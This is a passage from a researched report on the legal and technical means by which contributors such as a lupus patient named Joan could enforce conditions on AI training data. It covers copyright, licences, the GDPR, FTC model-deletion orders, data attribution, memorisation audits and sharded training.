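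None of this helps a contributor who has no copyright. In the UK, a speaker normally owns the copyright in her words once someone has recorded them, while whoever arranged the recording owns the copyright in the recording itself. Archives often ask speakers to sign over the copyright in their words, and after that only the archive can sue for infringement. Joan has an even weaker claim over her medical notes, because hospital staff wrote them and copyright does not protect facts such as a blood pressure reading.

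### When a developer needs no licence

A condition on a licence binds a developer only if the developer needed the licence. In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission, depending on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Federal trial judges reached different results in 2025 on whether AI training is fair use. In February Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a company had trained a rival legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court cases. In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince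 Chhabria also found for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But he attributed the result to the plaintiffs' weak evidence, and said that training on protected work without permission would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing books. Rulings by trial judges do not bind other courts. Oetken cited *Bartz* but left open whether Lovo's training was fair use, since Lovo had barely argued the point.

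All three cases depended partly on market harm. Joan gave her interviews away to help other patients, so they have almost no market to damage. Her reasons for setting conditions are personal, and fair use probably leaves contributors like her with the least control. A novelist who sells licences would have more evidence of market harm to show a judge.

Even if training is fair use, Joan's archive can keep its recordings behind a login and release them only to developers who sign a contract. The contract may forbid things that copyright law would allow, but it is less certain that a US court would enforce such a term. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist, and Mark Lemley, a law professor, explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that enforcement may depend on the kind of use, whom the term is meant to stop and which federal circuit hears the case.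 One reason is preemption, the rule that state law, including contract law, may not override the balance that Congress struck in copyright. The archive has even less bargaining power over recordings already on the open web, because a developer can copy them without signing anything.

In the EU, by contrast, the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For work published online, the reservation should be machine-readable, so an opt-out signal in a website's code can have legal effect. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

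A reservation can only refuse permission or leave it in place, but a commercial developer needs a licence to mine reserved work, and the rights holder can put conditions in that licence. This gives European rights holders a bargaining position that American ones lose wherever training is fair use. A reservation covers only copying that happens after it is made, and its wording can make it ineffective. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset for training image models. The agency selling the picture had a notice on its website, in ordinary English, forbidding automated downloading. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, partly because a notice in ordinary language was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

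Universities and other research organisations have a stronger right. For scientific research, they may mine works they can lawfully access. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. In the EU, Joan's archive would therefore have more legal power to stop a software company with lawful access from mining her interviews than to stop a university with the same access.

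### Licences that pass their terms on

Some licences contain their own flow-down clause. The licence that Jacobsen used required every copy to carry the copyright notices and the file of terms, so that each new user would know the terms. ShareAlike terms, which appear in some Creative Commons licences and resemble those of the Linux operating system, go further by requiring anyone who adapts the work and publishes the result to offer it under the same licence. The Creative Commons version also treats each new recipient as receiving an offer directly from the original author, so the author's claim does not depend on every company in between having passed on the terms.

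Suppose Joan's archive publishes its transcripts under a ShareAlike licence and a developer trains a model on them. The archive would face two obstacles in requiring the developer to release the model on the same terms. Creative Commons licences state that they do not apply where an exception to copyright, such as fair use, already permits the use. If training needs permission, the archive must still show that the model is an adaptation of the transcripts.

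Two European courts came close to that second question in November 2025 and gave different answers about whether a model contains its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because they had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. Both were first-instance rulings, open to appeal. They suggest that a ShareAlike claim is strongest where a model can reproduce the work and weakest for most training data, which leaves no recognisable trace.

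ShareAlike also doesn't suit Joan's purposes, because it guarantees the next user the same freedoms, including the freedom to build software that nobody supervises. A behavioural-use licence lets people use a dataset or model but forbids a list of uses, and requires them to include the same list in any agreement under which they share it. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or an adapted version must include the restrictions as an enforceable term and tell later users about them. The licence also covers new models trained to imitate BLOOM's output, in an attempt to stop developers from copying the model's abilities without copying its weights.

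Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence and the Montreal Data License, which sets out categories of permitted use, work similarly. Whether their terms bind someone who never accepted them depends on what the licensor owns. Te Hiku's recordings are probably protected by copyright, so it could argue that a stranger who copies them outside its terms is infringing. That argument is much weaker once someone has turned the recordings into model weights.

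Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, which may be purely functional, or most of what a model generates. A licence gives permission for something the licensor could otherwise prevent. If the licensor has no right over the weights, a stranger who obtains a copy needs no permission, and a list of forbidden uses is only an offer of a contract that the stranger can ignore. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use the words they look up. People who accepted the terms do have a contract with the licensor, but a court might find that copyright law overrides it.

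Courts have considered few of these doubts. Henderson and Lemley report that by 2025 companies had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but no model developer had sought damages or a court order. They take this as a sign that the companies share their doubts. It could also mean that most offenders are hard to find or not worth suing, which would be just as bad for a contributor who depends on the terms. Suspension is a real sanction, but it works only when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

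They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid. They think private terms deter honest safety research, hinder competitors, and give companies something like ownership of material that nobody should own. This is a good argument against letting developers write the rules for everyone, but it is weaker against Joan, who wants to control a recording of herself and has no competitors to exclude. Legislatures can also require private terms. California's AI Transparency Act makes large developers require their licensees, by contract, to keep a system able to mark its output as AI-generated. A statute could require a contract term on human review in the same way, and that term would then no longer depend on whether anyone had rights in the weights.

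### Donors who tried to move their samples

People who give blood or tissue have no copyright to license, so their claim has to rest on a contract or on ownership. William Catalona, a prostate surgeon, built a collection of samples at Washington University in St. Louis. It held more than 270,000 samples from over 30,000 donors, according to News On 6's *Appellate Court Sides With Washington University*. He used it to show that a blood test could screen for prostate cancer.

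When Catalona left for Northwestern University, he wrote to his patients and invited them to request that their samples go with him. About 6,000 of the 10,000 patients he contacted did so, according to Drug Discovery Trends' *When it comes to biological materials*. Washington University refused and in August 2003 asked a court to declare that it owned the samples. It won in 2006. Several patients joined Catalona's appeal, but the Eighth Circuit ruled against them in *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007).

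Wayne State University's *Court ruling favors school in Catalona case* (2007) describes this as the first federal appeals court decision on whether research participants own their samples. The three judges agreed that the patients had made an irrevocable gift. Mondaq's *Ownership of Biological Samples and Clinical Data II* summarises the ruling as holding that people who knowingly and voluntarily give samples to a particular institution for medical research keep no ownership that would let them send the samples elsewhere. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008. The university's medical school welcomed the outcome as support for research institutions, but Catalona said that it should have respected patients who "took the trouble to request" the transfer in writing.

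The patients were trying to attach a new instruction to a donation they had already made, so the ruling leaves room for a donor who writes a condition on the form at the outset and gets the institution to accept it. Few forms have a space for that, and Joan was lucky that the staff at her archive listened to her.

As owner of the samples, Washington University could decide which researchers received them and on what terms, a power its donors lacked. An institution with good rules can use that power to protect people. The university would have lost any tissue it sent to Northwestern, whereas Joan's archive can send her interviews to a second institution and still have them. If her deposit form makes the recordings an outright gift, with no written terms, the archive could refuse a lupus charity she would have liked to help and supply a voice-cloning company instead. Under the reasoning in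 *Catalona*, a later letter from her would probably not change either decision.

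## What data protection law and regulators can enforce

In Europe, Joan keeps some rights over her recordings even if she gave them to the archive outright. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, no matter who owns the file. Any organisation that decides why and how to use the data is a "controller" and owes her duties directly, so the developer has duties to her even though it dealt only with the archive.

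### Rights that come without a contract

A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. If it relies on consent, Joan's consent must be free, informed, specific and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove that she gave it. Her agreement to "help improve our services" would be poor evidence that she had agreed to the training of a commercial voice model. Researchers can ask for broader consent, covering an area of research.

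A person who has consented can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. The controller must then stop the processing that relied on her consent. She can also have the data erased, unless another legal basis covers the processing or erasure would seriously damage a research project. The controller must tell everyone who received the data that it has been erased, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Training that a developer lawfully carried out before she withdrew remains lawful.

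Controllers also may not collect data for one purpose and use it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, they look at how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. A controller that relied on consent cannot use this test and must ask for consent again or find a statute that allows the new use. The GDPR treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if there are safeguards, though lawyers disagree about how far this helps a controller that started with consent.

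A limit on Joan's permission therefore has legal force even without a contract. If she agreed only to the training of a model that summarises interviews, a developer that uses her interviews to clone her voice has a new purpose and needs a new legal basis.

### Legitimate interests instead of consent

Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR, which does not rank them. Commercial developers commonly rely on "legitimate interests" instead, so they do not ask for consent. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) explains how this basis applies to AI. The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot to help users. It must need the personal data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way of getting the same result. People's rights and interests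 must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on whether people could reasonably have expected the use.

People whose data a developer uses on this basis can object, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Joan could object to voice cloning and leave other uses alone, so an objection can limit how her data is used. But she cannot use one to make the developer promise something, such as human review in clinics. She also has to know about the training before she can object to it.

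Regulators can give a developer credit for measures that make objecting easier. The EDPB's examples include an unconditional opt-out before training starts, a delay between collecting data and using it, and respect for websites that refuse scraping. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), an EDPB consultation draft from July, repeats the advice to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping. An opt-out signal can therefore count in data protection law as well as in copyright. In May 2025 a Cologne appeals court refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on its adult users' public posts. It accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, partly because users could object or make their posts private beforehand.

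Joan's interviews have stronger protection than an ordinary post because they concern her health. The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a further exception applies, such as explicit consent, certain research under national or EU law, or her clear decision to make the information public. The Board cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item without an exception makes the whole collection unlawful. Taken literally, that would make almost any large scrape of the web unlawful. The Cologne court avoided this result by holding that, when users' posts contain other people's sensitive details, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. That reasoning would not help a developer that deliberately acquires several hundred interviews about lupus. The developer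 would probably need Joan's explicit consent, and so would have to deal with her terms.

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so if the archive could remove everything that might identify Joan from her transcripts, the GDPR would not limit how anyone used them. Replacing her name with a code would not make them anonymous for the archive, which holds the key. But in September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The GDPR could therefore protect a transcript at the archive but not the same transcript at the developer.

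### When a model counts as anonymous

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data, and the Board answered that it sometimes is. If a developer designs a model to reproduce information about people in its training data, the model cannot be anonymous. One of the Board's examples is a generative model adapted to imitate a particular person's voice, which is the kind of clone Joan fears.

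Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data in their weights. A regulator can treat such a model as anonymous only if both the chance of extracting someone's data from it and the chance of obtaining that data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, are insignificant. The regulator considers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's staff can use.

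The test applies to each person in the training data, so a developer cannot rely on a low average risk. It has to document how it chose and filtered its data, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the records do not support its claim that the model is anonymous, the regulator can find that it has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. The model that predicts kidney damage from test results has a good chance of being anonymous. A large language model trained on Joan's transcripts would be a harder case, particularly if it could repeat passages of them.

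### What unlawful training means for later users

If the developer trained on Joan's interviews without any legal basis, a regulator could fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If those measures would not work, the regulator could order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order was proportionate. The regulator would consider the cost, the seriousness of the breach and whether retraining could fix the problem.

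The Board then considers three situations after training.

| Does the model still hold personal data? | Who runs it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | Regulators decide case by case. The breach counts against a developer that relies on legitimate interests |
| Yes | Another company | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
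| No | Either | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the breach does not make its use unlawful |

The second row would give Joan a claim against a company far down the chain. If the language model retained her data, the software company that adapted the model for clinics should have asked how the developer obtained that data. The greater the risk to people like her, the more carefully it should have asked. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with data protection law, but the Board does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

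The third row is much less favourable to Joan. A developer that breaks her terms and then makes the model properly anonymous can still face penalties for the training, but its customers are not liable. This is consistent if the law's purpose is to stop others from learning about Joan, since an anonymous model reveals nothing about her. But it gives her no say in what her interviews help to build, which is what most conditions are for.

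National regulators should take the opinion into account, but it does not cover sensitive data, compatible purposes or automated decisions, all of which matter to Joan.

### Enforcement since the opinion

Three days after the Board adopted its opinion, the Italian regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had used people's data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The court considered only the first, which it held was enough to annul the order, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*.

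The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). It ruled on jurisdictional grounds and never examined whether OpenAI had a legal basis, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. A Cross-Border Data Forum analysis (2026), written before the court published its reasons, questioned the size of the fine but found the underlying breaches difficult to contest.

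For cross-border cases, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. OpenAI made Ireland its base in February 2024, after the Italian investigation had begun, and most of the large American technology companies are also based there. Much therefore depends on the Irish Data Protection Commission. In 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts from a period of about twelve weeks. More often it supervises companies by reviewing their plans and recommending changes. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of this work on AI, including companies' choice of legal basis and people's right to object. On 4 December 2026, the commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it was in talks with several global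 technology companies about AI agents and related training.

The UK, which kept a close copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has taken a similar approach. Burt (2026) reports in *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* that ten developers have promised the British regulator to improve their data protection practices. Unlike a fine, such talks can change a product before its release, but contributors do not take part in them.

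Joan could also complain to her regulator for free, sue the controller, or ask a campaign group to act for her. Any fine would go into public funds, so she would receive money only as compensation for harm she could prove. The harm can be emotional, but the sums are small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of one's data is harm in itself, and suggested that about €100 might be suitable for a Facebook user whose details had leaked. Joan would also have to know that a developer had used her data. Privacy International's *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* warns that rights of access, erasure and objection weaken when companies can no longer tell what personal data they hold.

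### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon settle the argument over legitimate interests in developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. One new article would let developers rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Member states at first resisted, and a compromise text dated 15 April 2026 rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They had changed their minds by 21 October, when they agreed the negotiating position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

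Article 88 bis of the October text would let developers use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, and that people could object whatever legal basis the developer relied on. Training material could contain health and other sensitive data only as an incidental leftover. Developers that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

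The campaign group noyb, led by the privacy lawyer Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation". In *AI*, it argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened in the context of AI, and that the promised safeguards already exist. The second point is right, since people can already object to processing based on legitimate interests. The first goes too far if the law still requires a weighing of interests, as Cornelißen reads the text, but a regulator would find it harder to rule against processing that the law expressly names as acceptable.

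For Joan the change might matter less than the campaign suggests. Her archive collected health data on purpose, so a developer could not treat it as incidental. A related article could affect her more, by confirming that coded data is not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. The data would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who could. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states did keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

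None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

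### India's narrower list of grounds

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 relies more on consent than the GDPR does. To process personal data, a company needs either consent for a stated purpose or a purpose on a short list of "legitimate uses", such as a medical emergency. The list has no equivalent to the GDPR's general ground of legitimate interests. A hospital chain that collected patients' details to book appointments would therefore usually need new consent to train a model on them, and patients could later withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

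The Act also requires consent to be "unconditional". This seems aimed more at companies that require unnecessary data in exchange for a service than at contributors who want to set terms. But the Act gives contributors no procedure for setting terms. It does not cover information that people have made public about themselves, so a person's blog post about their own lupus would have no protection. It also exempts research that follows official standards and does not lead to decisions about particular people.

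Someone with a complaint must first take it to the company and can then go to the Data Protection Board of India. Fines go to the state, the Act provides no compensation, and a person who makes a false or frivolous complaint risks a fine of up to 10,000 rupees. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, the duties on consent do not start until May 2027. The Act also faces a constitutional challenge, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses in a chapter on data protection law.

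### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal data protection law. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and breaking a promise to customers about their data may count as deception. Between 2021 and 2023, the FTC used this power and a law protecting children online to make companies destroy models as well as data.

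Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on, but for most users it was already on and they could not switch it off. The company combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the face data of users who had not agreed, along with any models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

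The following year WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying their parents or getting parental consent. WW agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly matched thousands of customers. In 2023 the FTC treated the company's failure to guard against these errors as unfair, so this case, unlike the other two, did not depend mainly on what the people in the photographs had been told. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also ordered the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third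 parties to do the same. Of the three orders, this one comes closest to regulating how people use a system's output, which is what Joan's review condition is about.

The FTC applied the same remedy to the doorbell-camera company Ring in 2023 and the antivirus company Avast in 2024. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on the data of about 40 million users of the payment service Kakao Pay, who had not agreed to the transfer. That order is encouraging for contributors because it applied to a company that had received the data from someone else.

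American policy has since moved the other way. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. The order concerned fake reviews, not training data, but the decision shows that a company can escape an order when the government's priorities change. But the rules for children have become stricter. Since April 2026, companies have had to get separate parental consent under the FTC's revised rule before disclosing a child's data to others for AI training.

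Joan could not bring a case of this kind herself, because only the government can sue under the statute. She could complain to the FTC, but it would not have to act. The FTC also has no authority over most non-profit organisations, which would probably exclude her archive but not the developer. Ring's customers shared about $5.6 million in refunds, but Everalbum's users received no money and WW's penalty went to the government.

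Illinois's biometric privacy law gives people more power. It requires a company to explain in writing why it is collecting someone's voiceprint, and for how long, and to get the person's written release. If a company takes a voiceprint without doing this, the person can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without having to prove a loss.

### Which conditions have the law behind them

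European law sets a few conditions that apply even if Joan doesn't write them down. A developer that relies on her consent must keep to the stated purpose, ask again for any new purpose, and stop when she withdraws consent. Because she gave health data, the developer will often have to rely on consent. India will impose similar duties on companies once its Act takes effect. In the United States, an adult contributor has few such automatic protections outside states like Illinois.

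People whose voices have been cloned have the strongest position, because by the Board's reasoning a voice clone remains personal data whoever holds it. Every company in the EU that runs Joan's clone needs its own legal basis, however many times the model has changed hands. This is the closest the law comes to a condition that stays with a model when it is passed on.

Most American enforcement is based on promises developers have made. If a developer publicly promises never to sell voice data, or to delete recordings when users leave, the FTC can enforce that promise. In Europe, a promise also affects what contributors can reasonably expect, and a developer that breaks one will find it harder to show that its interests outweigh theirs. Archives therefore benefit from requiring developers to publish their promises as well as sign them.

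Data protection law does not support some popular conditions unless a company adopts them. A contributor cannot use the law to require that a model be open to everybody, that no company profit from it, or that an anonymous model serve only patients. Joan cannot use it to require human review either. The GDPR has a rule on automated decisions, but it protects the patient whose case the software decides, and Joan cannot invoke it on that patient's behalf. However, if the software company advertises that a person checks every suggestion and knows that clinics have stopped checking, an American regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

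## Whether a condition can be kept once a model is trained

A legal right does little for Joan if the developer has no practical way to respect it. Her conditions cover her interviews, but the clinic sees only the output of a model trained on them along with everyone else's data. To keep her conditions, the developer has to work out which outputs depend on her interviews, control how the whole model is used, or remove her contribution from it.

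### Tracing an output to a record

Joan's influence on an answer is the difference her interviews made to it. To measure it exactly, a developer would train the model with her interviews and again without them, then compare the answers. Doing this for every contributor would take one training run each. Even then the result could mislead, because two runs on the same data differ slightly by chance, and that difference may be larger than the effect of one person's words. Contributors can also influence an answer as a group. If thirty contributors describe the same symptom, leaving out any one may change nothing, although leaving out all thirty would change the answer.

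Researchers therefore try to estimate influence without retraining, often with a formula called an influence function. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. If *g* is the push from Joan's sentence and *q* is the push that training on the model's answer would give, the influence score is *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*. *H* corrects for how sharply the model's average error curves around its final weights, and the score is high when the two pushes point the same way after this correction. *H* has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to compute for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

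In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on language models small enough to retrain. In one test, they trained one model on a large body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain simple facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact that only the first model had learned, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. At best, 35 per cent of those sentences mentioned both names in the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the sentences that one method picked mentioned only one of the names, so a sentence about Warsaw's trams could outrank one naming it as the capital.

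The scores did better on grammar. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the same construction. Influence functions evidently detect something real, but they are too rough to show whether Joan's interview contributed to a particular answer. The researchers warn that relying on them could lead to unfair compensation or the removal of the wrong data.

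They also found that removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's score on the facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The drop was small partly because the removal also eliminated some wrong answers that had been competing with right ones. But a model can evidently also reach the same answer in several ways. If Joan withdrew and the developer retrained without her data, her influence would be gone, but the clinic's software might still give exactly the same answers about lupus.

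Tracing a model's outputs to its training data is still unreliable in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a more promising method. It adjusts one copy of the model towards a given output and another copy away from it, then finds the training examples on which the two copies differ most. The results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

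Checking such results takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the retraining needed to check the attributions took about 5,700 hours on a single AI chip. Different attribution methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer that owed contributors a share of its income would have a reason to do so.

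Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call attribution "still largely unsolved". They add that it requires openness about training data, which commercial services don't currently offer. They also point out that attribution can work for whole datasets as well as for single documents. Attribution is much easier for whole datasets, because one extra training run can show a developer what an archive's collection contributed. Payment in proportion to influence is therefore a more realistic condition for Joan's archive than for Joan.

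### When a model repeats its training data

Memorised text is the exception, because the output shows where it came from. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers recovered long, nearly word-for-word passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. Models memorise repeated text most easily, and a famous novel has many copies online. Joan's transcripts may exist only in her archive, so models are probably less likely to memorise them.

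Tests on health records are fairly reassuring. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and Ramnarayan (2026) trained small models on hospital records and gave each patient a random yes-or-no label, which a model could recover only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, recovery reached 0.549 for patients in the training data and stayed at chance for the others. The researchers also deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and it scored almost perfectly, so the test could detect strong memorisation. The attacks they tried found weak traces of the group as a whole but could not reliably extract an individual's information. *Extracting books* suggests that larger models may behave differently, and *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) concludes that no single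 attack reveals the whole risk.

A developer can block outputs that closely match the archive's transcripts. That would keep a condition against reproducing Joan's words, but it would do little for her condition against misrepresentation, which concerns things she never said and so wouldn't match anything in the archive.

### Keeping the model with the data

If nobody can say which outputs depend on which people's data, an institution can apply its terms to the whole model. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does this for models trained on human genetic data that researchers may use only for an approved project. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) classifies a generative model trained on such data, including its weights, as a "data derivative". Researchers had already agreed not to share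 derivatives with anyone outside their approved project.

Researchers may train generative models on NIH data if NIH has approved the use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. A team that still needs its model can apply to renew the project. NIH's rule protects participants without anyone having to show that a model contains a particular person's data.

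In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published that May, NIH called the restriction a pause, explained that models might memorise and leak the underlying data, and asked for ideas on how to share the models safely. The pause has now lasted twenty months, and NIH does not appear to have issued the promised guidance. A broader draft policy on controlled data, which NIH (2025) published in December, does not mention generative models. Comments on the draft closed in March 2026, and Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes still showed it as under consideration in late November.

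NIH also avoids the weakness of long contractual chains by approving each recipient itself, instead of trusting one company to bind the next. Its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) covers software developers on federally supported projects. They may never sell derivatives of the data, and must destroy them when the work ends. A developer's partner without federal funding must accept the same terms by contract, submit its own application and co-sign an agreement. The terms don't name AI models, so their effect on a model depends on whether it counts as a derivative.

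Genomics England, which holds the genomes of many British patients, lets researchers train models inside its research environment but not export them, according to its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*. Researchers may take out test statistics and those outputs that pass its export rules. Genomics England will not approve a project that aims to train a model and then remove it, although it is reviewing the policy. After concerns about UK Biobank's data, the UK government now expects major holders of genomic data to use secure environments, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

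A model confined to a research environment cannot help patients in an ordinary clinic, and destroying the model makes the published results harder to check. AMIA (2026), an association of specialists in medical informatics, has urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let regulators require hosted access, which is less drastic. NIH already permits something similar in a few cases with imputation servers, which fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with many other genomes. On one, users upload their data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes everything after seven days. In its December draft, NIH asks whether approved researchers should be able to run their own servers, provided that a federal agency funds or operates them. Joan's archive could require hosted access for the kidney model,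 so that a clinic would send test results and receive a probability. The archive could also copy NIH's definition of a derivative into its data use agreement to remove any doubt about whether the agreement covers the weights.

### Training a model in parts

A developer can also prepare for withdrawals before training starts. In sharded training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described in 2021, the developer divides the data into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate small model on each. The developer then combines the models' outputs by majority vote or averaging. Each person's data goes into one shard, so if Joan withdraws, the developer retrains only that shard's model.

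The saving depends on how many people withdraw. Suppose there are S shards and k people withdraw at random. One withdrawal misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all k miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵏ. On average, the developer must retrain S(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ) shards.

| People who withdraw | Share of the model to retrain, 20 shards | Share of the model to retrain, 200 shards |
|---|---|---|
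| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

Few people have withdrawn from projects that make withdrawal easy, such as RUDY, so an archive the size of Joan's might have only one withdrawal, and the developer would retrain one shard in twenty. But fifty people might leave together if the developer did something they disliked. Retraining a shard takes 5 per cent of the compute of a full training run, so handling the fifty requests one at a time would take as much compute as two and a half full runs. Handling them together would take 92 per cent of a run, little less than retraining an ordinary model once. Sharding therefore helps most when withdrawals are rare or when the developer has promised to act on each one quickly.

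Using more shards reduces the retraining, but each small model then learns from less data. With 200 shards, each model trains on 0.5% of the records. A model that predicts kidney damage from a few test results might still work, given records from enough patients. A language model would perform much worse, because it needs an enormous amount of text to write well.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving every data owner the same starting point, a model with 7 billion weights trained on public text. Each owner takes a copy, keeps the public part fixed, and trains an additional module on its own data without sharing that data. A router combines the modules and selects which of them process each piece of text. The full version has eight modules, including the public one, and uses four at a time. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's module.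 This also removes the effect of the owner's data, because the other modules were not trained on it.

Shi and colleagues tested this by removing a module trained on news from FlexOlmo. The model became worse at writing news stories, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. The full model averaged 52.4 across a range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller comparison, a similar model trained on all the data together, with twice the computing, scored 51.5 against FlexOlmo's 47.8. That seems a modest loss in performance for being able to take data out. However, the experiment only simulated private owners, using public or formerly public text in place of closed collections.

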